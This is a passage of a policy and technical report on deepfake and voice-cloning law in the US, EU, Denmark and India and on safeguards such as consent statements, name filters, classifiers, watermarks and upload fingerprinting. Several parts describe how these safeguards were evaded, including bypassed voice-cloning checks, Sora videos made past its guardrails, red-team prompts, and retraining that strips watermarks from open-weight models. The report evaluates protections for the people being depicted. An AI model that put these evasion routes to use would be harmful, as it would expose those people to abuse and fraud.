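A platform that made no good-faith effort to meet these duties would owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work. The bill also counts as an intellectual property law for purposes of Section 230. For the new federal claim, this would end the disagreement between the Ninth and Third Circuits, and a platform could no longer safely ignore the singer's letter.

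### Who would judge a joke

The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, oppose the bill. According to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, critics warn of a "heckler's veto", in which one complaint silences lawful speech, and NetChoice's Amy Bos argues that platforms would have a financial incentive to remove too much. Cruz voted for the bill in committee but raised free speech concerns there, as did Senators Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* also mentions Alex Padilla's remarks on the burden for platforms. On the Senate floor, Cruz asked whether the bill could reach satire from The Onion or the AI videos that President Trump shares.

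Blackburn replied that the bill does not threaten free speech and is aimed at online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", after hearings and committee votes. Neither reply addresses the objection that the bill could lead to the removal of jokes. Critics are not defending scams, and even a well-prepared bill could have that effect.

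The text excludes news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. Anyone who sends a notice without considering those exclusions in good faith owes at least $25,000. This deters careless complaints, and the Indian orders contain no similar penalty.

Even so, the critics are right about the incentives. If a platform thinks there is a one in ten chance that a court will find that a parody doesn't qualify for the bill's exclusion, keeping the video up costs it an expected $2,500 in minimum damages, plus legal fees. Few videos earn that much. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. That limit doesn't cover a mistake about whether a parody qualifies for the exclusion, because a realistic parody of a president is still a digital replica.

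The user who made the joke would have to send a counter-notice signed in front of a notary, under penalty of perjury, and agree to be sued in federal court. The platform could then restore the video after at least 14 days, but wouldn't have to. Removing the notary requirement and extending the damages limit to cover reasonable beliefs about parody would fix much of this without weakening the rule for toolmakers.

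Technology companies are divided over the bill. OpenAI, IBM, YouTube and TikTok support it, according to the office of Rep. Salazar, one of its House sponsors. The protection for general tools is an obvious attraction for OpenAI.

### TAKE IT DOWN and the platform's 48 hours

When Cruz objected to NO FAKES, he pointed to his own TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. He had introduced that bill to the Senate with the story of a high school student who used AI to "nudify" a classmate's picture and shared it on social media. The classmate's parents reported the picture without success (Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024)). Cruz too had asked for unanimous consent, but Senator Cory Booker blocked him.

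The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. The act does not give the person in the image a right to sue.

The act also does not regulate the tool. The student's classmate can have the picture taken down, but the act does not require the company that sold the nudification app to stop making other such pictures. The act's definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so the picture of Jane Doe in a revealing bikini would probably fall outside it. "South Carolina Roe", whose images never appeared on X, would have had nothing to ask a platform to remove.

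### Marks and bans in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on developers, which it calls providers. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a system that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. The marks must be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible. If one company trains a model and another sells a tool built on it, the duty falls on the company that sells the tool. The act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, though a person who downloads such a system may be able to remove the marking code.

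The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026, delayed the start date by four months for systems that were already on the market. Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the dates as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones. Both dates have passed.

Under Article 50(4), businesses that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. If the work is evidently satirical or artistic, they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil it. The creator who cloned Manfred Lehmann's voice would now have to tell his viewers that the voice is artificial, but he would not need Lehmann's consent under this article. India's IT Rules don't require consent either.

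The Omnibus also added prohibitions to Article 5, the act's list of banned practices. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put nudification apps or AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material on the EU market, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. A regulator can act before anyone has used the app on a particular person. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

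Grok is again a harder case than an app sold for undressing people, because undressing people is one of many things it has been able to do. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, said that the ban lets authorities act "if providers do not address AI systems that compromise fundamental rights", as quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. This suggests that Parliament did not want a company to escape the ban merely because its system also writes code. If regulators apply the ban that way, it will cover more products than either American test based on a product's main purpose. No enforcement decision has been reported in the ban's first days.

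### Denmark's rule on imitations

Denmark's government has proposed adding a right for everyone to the Copyright Act. According to the patent firm Dennemeyer, Section 73a of the bill would prohibit sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice with the public without consent until 50 years after the person's death. A separate provision protects artists' performances. Claimants would not need to be famous or to show commercial use.

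The bill exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, or criticism of power or society, unless they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Platforms may find this test easier to apply than the American wording about "bona fide" satire, because it depends on harm rather than on the quality of the satire.

Danish legislators chose to regulate the publication of imitations but not the tools used to make them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that their bill would give people a legal basis for using the Digital Services Act's procedures against unauthorised imitations. A platform that received a clear notice would then have to remove the content or risk losing its safe harbour. A developer would be responsible only if it published the imitation itself.

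The planned start date was 1 July 2026. A month earlier, the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026) still described the text as a draft, and it is unclear whether the Danish parliament has adopted it since.

### Who owes what

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Maker of the tool | Platform | Person or business that publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | In force since 1 July 2024 | Must not knowingly supply a tool whose main purpose or function is producing an identifiable person's unauthorised voice or likeness | Liable if it knowingly makes an unauthorised voice or likeness available, unless Section 230 protects it | Must not knowingly publish an unauthorised voice or likeness |
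| NO FAKES Act, US | Bill, blocked in the Senate on 30 September | Must not knowingly offer a product designed or promoted for unauthorised replicas of identified people | Must remove replicas after notice; upload sites must also block matching copies | Needs consent, with exceptions such as parody |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, US | In force; removal duty since 19 May 2026 | No specific duty | Must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | Commits a crime by knowingly publishing them without consent |
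| AI Act, Article 50 | In force; marking duty covers older systems since 2 December | Must mark synthetic output | No separate duty | Businesses must disclose deepfakes |
| AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Apply since 2 December | Must not put nudification apps or systems for child abuse material on the market | No separate duty | Other laws govern the publication of images |
| Danish bill, section 73a | Draft in June; adoption unclear | No specific duty | Must act on clear notices under the Digital Services Act | Needs consent, with exceptions such as satire |

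## Safeguards: what courts have ordered, what plaintiffs demand and how well each works

Only the court orders in this table are legally binding, and all of them are interim or provisional. Plaintiffs describe some measures as standard, but that is an allegation about good practice, and no court has held that the developers they sued must adopt those measures.

| Status | Safeguard | Case or company |
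|---|---|---|
| Ordered by a court | Generate no undressing images of people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent | Offlimits v. xAI |
| Ordered by a court | Create or use no AI voice model that imitates the singer | Nautiyal v. Jammable |
| Ordered by a court | Remove listed chatbots within 36 hours | Sinha v. Character Technologies |
| Ordered by a court | Remove listed posts and disclose who posted them | Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios |
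| Ordered by a court | Remove further copies that the plaintiff reports, or raise doubts with him | Warikoo v. John Doe |
| Pleaded as missing | Filtered training data, outside testing, prompt filters, protective system prompts and image classifiers | Doe v. X.AI |
| Pleaded as missing | An effective filter for artists' names | Isbell v. Suno |
| Adopted voluntarily | A spoken consent statement before cloning | Descript |
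| Adopted voluntarily | Opt-in likenesses, blocks on public figures, classifiers, watermarks and signed metadata | OpenAI's Sora 2 |
| Adopted voluntarily | Filters for artists' names and for uploaded recordings | Suno |

The judges ordered results or removals and let the companies decide how to achieve them. A company that relies on a safeguard may therefore have to prove that it works. Golunova notes that in Amsterdam, xAI and X described their filters but failed to show that the filters worked.

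### Proof of consent before cloning

The simplest check is a box that the customer ticks to confirm that he has the right to clone a voice. It gives the company something to point to in a dispute, but it stops only people who are unwilling to lie. A better check has four steps:

1. The service displays a sentence in which the speaker agrees to the cloning. The wording changes each time, so an old recording won't fit.
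2. The speaker reads it aloud, and speech recognition confirms the words.
3. Software compares the voice in the statement with the voice in the sample.
4. The service builds the clone only if both checks succeed, and keeps the statement as a record.

In March 2025, four of six voice-cloning products lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning, according to *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a summary of a review by the American non-profit Consumer Reports. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo relied on a tick-box, according to NBC Miami. Resemble AI required customers to record audio in real time, but the researchers easily got round this. Only Descript, which asked for a specific spoken statement, had a safeguard they considered somewhat effective.

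Opening an account also did little to identify the customer. Thomas Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked only for a name and an email address.

The review showed that some checks could be defeated, but not how often. One successful unauthorised clone is enough to show that a tick-box doesn't verify anything. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that some of the information came from the companies themselves and that some companies didn't reply. The products may also have changed since.

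By July 2026, when UCLA law students tested Speechify for the Consumer Federation of America, the service had a script for customers to read. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, alleges that reading the script doesn't establish that the person being cloned has agreed. The students cloned one private person and one public figure who had not licensed his voice, and say that the service stopped neither attempt. They also say that the clones read out known scam scripts, including one in which a frightened grandchild asks for $5,000 in bail.

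These are allegations from one set of tests, and they don't include a failure rate. The students make the legal argument that presenting an ineffective check as real protection deceives consumers, because people reasonably assume that the company verifies the answer. If a regulator agreed, any company that presented such a check as protection could be worse off than if it had said it had no safeguard.

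A strict check can also shut out legitimate users. Someone who has lost her voice to illness may want a clone made from old recordings, but she can't read out a new sentence to pass the check. A service would need another way for her to prove who she is, probably with a human reviewer.

Even consent to a replica may not cover what people do with it. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 let users record their face and voice as a "cameo" and choose who could put them in videos. The journalist Katie Notopoulos opened hers to everyone. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, relays her account that a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant, and that his whole profile consisted of such videos of women. Willison doubts that anyone building a classifier could anticipate every fetish.

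OpenAI gave people some control after they had consented. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), they could see every video that included their character (the company's later name for a cameo), even other users' drafts. They could also delete those videos and withdraw access to the character. This is much better than a single permanent permission, but the person shown has to check the videos.

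### Refusing requests for named people

A name filter compares each prompt with a list of people the tool should not imitate. A basic version looks for exact names and common misspellings. A more capable version uses a language model to work out whom a prompt describes, since a customer can refer to an actor by his best-known role without naming him. If the filter finds a match, the tool refuses the request, or rewrites it in general terms, as Suno says it does with musicians.

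A name filter that lists every famous person will also block requests about other people who share those names. It will still miss most private individuals, because a company could hardly list everyone. The user who asked Grok to alter Jane Doe's photograph could upload the picture without typing her name, so a name filter would not have protected her.

In a statement quoted in *Jason Isbell et al. v. Suno, Inc* (2026), Suno says that it blocks song and album titles as well as artists' names, and stops users from uploading lyrics or recordings that match existing works. The musicians call the name filter a "pretext" and describe prompts that got through. These examples can prove that the filter sometimes fails, but not how often, because the musicians chose them. Suno's own logs could be used to measure the failure rate.

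Companies can avoid much of the trouble by listing people who have agreed instead of people to block. The musicians' complaint cites a service planned by Udio, a competitor of Suno, that would let customers use the voices of artists who opt in, with credit and payment for the artists. An artist who has never heard of Udio wouldn't have to do anything to stay out. But the tool would still need a way to recognise everyone else, which OpenAI found difficult.

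### Bryan Cranston and Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 by invitation on 30 September 2025. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the launch, describes an already strict policy. Users could not generate public figures from text, and OpenAI said it was blocking videos of any real person who had not consented through the cameo feature. It also restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people.

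Users nevertheless made videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, without his consent. He took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI, two large talent agencies and the agents' trade association issued a joint statement. In the statement, OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its guardrails for people who had not opted in (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

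TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* shows that the opt-in policy predated the complaint. The change was in how well OpenAI enforced it. The parties did not disclose what the company had altered or how often the earlier guardrails had failed, so outsiders can't tell how much the new ones helped. Cranston got a result within about three weeks without suing, but he had the backing of a union and two agencies.

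Five months later OpenAI relaxed one of its launch restrictions. On 23 March 2026 it announced that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after "attesting" that everyone shown had consented. It promised stricter content rules for these videos and a watermark whenever someone shared one. But its check for consent was a tick-box, a method that Consumer Reports had criticised in voice cloning a year before.

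There was little time to see how it worked. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI was closing the product. Axios linked the decision to the large amount of computing power Sora used, and a spokesperson said the research team would focus on simulating the physical world for robotics. Nothing in the article suggests that likeness complaints were the reason. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the version that other companies could build into their products.

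### Comparing outputs with protected voices and faces

A developer could also screen its tool's outputs for protected voices and faces. For voices, the developer first computes a voiceprint for each protected person who has registered. The tool then computes a voiceprint for each new output, compares it with every voiceprint on the register, and withholds the output if any similarity score passes a chosen threshold. Screening for faces works the same way, using facial measurements instead of voiceprints.

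The difficulty is the number of comparisons. Suppose each comparison wrongly reports a match with probability *f*. The chance that one comparison correctly finds no match is then 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all *N* of them do so is (1 − *f*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

With 10,000 protected voices, the results for a million harmless outputs are roughly as follows.

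| False match rate per comparison | Chance of at least one false match per output | Harmless outputs flagged per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 632,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 100 |

An error rate of one in 10,000 comparisons would make this tool useless. Even at one in a million, a service that produces a million outputs a day and runs 10,000 comparisons on each would wrongly withhold about 10,000 outputs a day, far more than a small team could review.

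The register would also have to be much longer if the law protected everybody, as the NO FAKES bill and the Danish proposal would. If all of Denmark's roughly six million people registered, a system with a false match rate of one in a million would flag 99.8 percent of harmless outputs.

The developer can lower *f* by requiring a higher score for a match, but it will then miss more real imitations. In David Greene's tests, for example, a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged NotebookLM's male host, but a threshold of 0.7 would not have.

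The formula also simplifies by assuming that matches are independent. Voices cluster by sex, age and accent, so an output that resembles one baritone newsreader probably resembles several. False matches would then be concentrated in fewer outputs, and the tool would flag fewer outputs than the formula predicts. That would help the developer, but the tool could reject someone whose natural voice resembles many others nearly every time.

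Better software can't fully solve the problem of soundalikes and lookalikes. A protected person's identical twin has the same face, so software that matches the two is working correctly. If every developer screened every output against a register, an unknown actor who sounded like a registered star might be unable to license his own voice. He would need a way to appeal with proof of identity, such as a live recording, and someone at the company would have to review it.

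For these reasons a general duty to screen every output against everyone would be a mistake. Narrower comparisons work much better:

- **Consent checks.** Comparing a consent statement with the sample to be cloned involves a single pair of voices. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the chance of a false match stays at 0.01 percent.
- **Prompts that name someone.** If a user asks for a particular singer, the tool needs to compare the result only with that singer.
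- **Menus of ready-made voices.** A company with 500 stock voices could compare each one with 10,000 registered voices before release. That is five million comparisons, which at one in a million would produce about five false matches. A person could listen to all five in an afternoon.

The menu check would suit companies like Lovo or Google, which chose the voices themselves. The company would still have to decide what to do about a real resemblance, but it would do so before millions of people had heard the voice and with the casting records available.

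Screening also raises a privacy problem, because a register of voiceprints is a store of biometric data. Illinois requires companies to get a written release before collecting such data. People who ask to join the register can sign a release. It is less clear who would sign for a private person whose voice a customer uploads, since the tool has to measure her voice to check whether she is on the register.

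### Classifiers on uploads and finished images

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort new ones. Given a picture, it might return a nudity score between 0 and 1, and the developer blocks any picture that scores above a set limit. Developers can run one classifier on the prompt, another on any photograph the user uploads and a third on the output.

Sora 2 had several such layers. It checked each prompt first and refused any whose words or images broke OpenAI's rules. After generating a video, it checked the frames, a description of the scene and a transcript of the speech. A separate model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies then reviewed the video in case the earlier checks had missed something. If a classifier detected a possible child in an uploaded image, stricter limits applied to everything made from it.

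OpenAI published error rates for this system, which few companies in these disputes have done. It ran thousands of prompts that testers had written to defeat the safeguards through a version of the model without its usual refusals, then measured how well the safeguards separated unsafe videos from harmless ones. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, the system blocked 98.4 percent of unsafe videos and passed 97.6 percent of harmless ones. For sexual content without a person's likeness, the figures were 96.04 and 96.2 percent.

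A stricter limit alone would have caught more unsafe videos but also blocked more harmless ones. Sora did better on both measures when a likeness was involved, so either OpenAI's detectors were better for likenesses or those test cases were easier.

Suppose users make a million requests that involve somebody's likeness, and one in a hundred is for sexual content. At these rates, 160 of those 10,000 requests would succeed. The system would also block about 23,800 harmless videos, more than twice the number of harmful ones it stopped. The real figures could be better, because ordinary users write less cunning prompts than the testers did and few harmless requests closely resemble prohibited ones.

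The rates also seem to cover only the check on finished videos. If a prompt filter independently stopped nine in ten of the bad requests beforehand, only 16 would succeed. But the two layers probably aren't independent, since a request subtle enough to get past one may well get past the other.

For Jane Doe's case against xAI, numbers like these are more useful than a list of what competitors do, because they suggest that a large company could block most sexual videos of real people while leaving most harmless ones alone. A jury could weigh that as evidence of a feasible safer design. Blocking most of these videos would not satisfy the Amsterdam order, because undressing even one resident of the Netherlands breaches it.

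OpenAI ran the tests itself, and its later safety post describes controls without external data on how well they work, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. OpenAI published results for sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and extremism, but gave no rate for the failure Cranston complained of, an ordinary video of a person who had not agreed to be in it.

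That omission reflects a limit of classifiers. A classifier can detect nudity in a picture, but not whether the woman in it consented. Harmful pictures also aren't always explicit. Doe appeared in a bikini, which a nudity classifier might pass because millions of lawful holiday photographs look the same. A tool could refuse only if it also checked that the original photograph showed her dressed. Comparing the picture before and after the edit is therefore probably a better test for this kind of abuse than inspecting the result alone.

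Checks on speech have a similar gap. Sora scanned transcripts, which can reveal a threat or a fraudulent sales pitch but not whose voice said the words. A clone of Cranston's voice reading a shopping list would therefore look harmless. OpenAI conceded in March 2026 that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

Marks help people find out that a replica is artificial, and sometimes which tool made it, but they don't stop anyone from making one. The EU and India now require some marks by law.

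Signed metadata works like a seal on an envelope. Sora used an industry standard called C2PA, and the process is roughly this:

1. The tool writes a short record of what made the file and when.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the file, a string of characters that changes if the content does.
3. It signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key that only the developer holds.
4. Anyone can use a matching public key to confirm that the developer signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since.

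A valid signature is strong evidence of where a file came from, but a missing one proves almost nothing, because the metadata is stored alongside the picture and is often lost when somebody takes a screenshot or a website converts the file.

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. A visible watermark shows viewers that the content is AI-generated. Sora's watermark moved around the frame, which made it harder to crop out. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that people don't notice but a detector can find. It can survive some editing, though heavy changes weaken it. Usually only the developer or its partners have the detector.

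OpenAI also kept searchable records of Sora's output so that its staff could compare a suspicious clip with what Sora had made. It said these tools could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy" but published no figure for either the search or its watermarks. A court would want to know how often each tool misses a Sora video and how often it attributes somebody else's video to Sora, since the second error could lead to a claim against the wrong developer.

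Traceability may help a plaintiff like Akira Nandan more than a label would, because a surviving mark could identify the toolmaker. But a label can reduce the harm that comes from people believing a picture is real. In *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), Doe alleges that nothing on the image showed that Grok had made it, and that she feared colleagues would think she had taken it herself. She missed about five hours of work, partly to tell people that it was fake. A visible label might have spared her some of the worry and lost time, but not the humiliation of strangers looking at the image.

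Often nobody detects the watermark in a cloned voice. The Philadelphia lawyer Gary Schildhorn told a Senate panel in 2023 about a call from someone who sounded like his son, weeping and saying he had been in a car accident and was in jail. Schildhorn was about to wire money when his real son rang. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) recounts his story and reports that Consumer Reports recommended watermarking AI audio, alongside individual consent statements. A watermark could help investigators who had a recording of such a call, but it would not have helped Schildhorn unless his phone or phone company had been scanning the call for it, which raises privacy questions.

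### Blocking repeat uploads

After a platform removes a replica, it can try to block copies by computing a fingerprint of the removed file, adding it to a list and comparing each new upload with the list. This protects against copies only on that platform, and the developer of the AI tool that made the replica has no part in it.

The strictest kind of fingerprint, the cryptographic hash, almost never matches the wrong file but misses any edited copy. A perceptual fingerprint can still match a picture after small changes. One simple version shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid and records a one or a zero for each of the 64 squares, depending on whether it is lighter or darker than average. A compressed copy might differ from the original in three squares, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 32. If the platform treats a difference of up to ten as a match, it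 will catch the compressed copy and ignore the unrelated picture.

Matching pictures has the same two problems as matching voices. A looser limit catches more edited copies, but also more pictures that merely have the same layout. A longer list produces more false matches, because the platform compares every upload with everything on it.

A fingerprint matches both a fake sermon and a news report that shows a clip of it, so the platform needs to give the news channel a quick way to object.

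A fingerprint also doesn't identify the person shown. If someone generates a new video of Ankur Warikoo with a different shirt and a different stock tip, the list won't contain its fingerprint. Finding the video would require the face or voice comparison described above, which produces false matches. Repeat blocking therefore works best against a single file that spreads widely, such as a sexual image of a classmate, and much less well against a swindler who can make a new video in minutes.

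### After the model is public

Most of these safeguards are separate programs around the model, so they fail once a developer publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters). A person who downloads the model can leave out the consent check, the name filter, the classifiers, the comparison with a register, and any software that adds metadata or a watermark after the picture is generated.

The developer of an open-weight model also loses the ability to correct a mistake. OpenAI could strengthen Sora's guardrails for all users within weeks of Cranston's complaint, and six months later it could switch the app off. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone use it. It also can't ban an abusive customer, because there is no account to close.

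Whatever the developer does therefore has to happen largely before release, and it has several options:

- **Choose the training data.** Besides filtering out sexual images, a developer can remove performers' names from the descriptions of recordings, which makes it harder to call up a particular singer.
- **Leave out the cloning component.** In many speech systems, one part measures a speaker's voice and another part speaks with those measurements. A developer can publish the second part with a fixed set of consenting voices and keep the first on its own servers.
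- **Put the watermark in the weights.** A developer can train a model so that its ordinary output carries a faint pattern, with no separate program to leave out.
- **Test the model as strangers will use it.** That means without its filters, and after further training on a small set of pictures or recordings.
- **Release in stages.** Offering the model as a hosted service first lets the developer see how people misuse it while it can still change its mind.

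None of these measures is permanent. Further training can restore an ability that the developer removed or weaken a built-in watermark, using far less data and computing power than the original training. Leaving out a cloning component only delays someone who has the skill to build a replacement. But the measures do make misuse require more effort and knowledge, which matters when the typical offender is a teenager with a classmate's photograph.

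After a model is released, it is more practical to act through the websites that host models, since they can take down versions retrained to imitate one singer. The developer can help by forbidding such versions in its licence, which gives it grounds to ask hosts to remove them, though it may have trouble enforcing the licence against an anonymous user.

Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, conceded that open-source cloning software complicates the case for safeguards on commercial products, Claburn reported. Determined criminals can download a free tool if ElevenLabs or Speechify checks for consent, but the objection has much less force for everyone else. People could already download tools for undressing photographs before December 2025, yet the flood of sexualised images on X began when Grok let users make them in two clicks. Most of those users would probably never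 have installed a model of their own, so a check on Grok would have stopped them.
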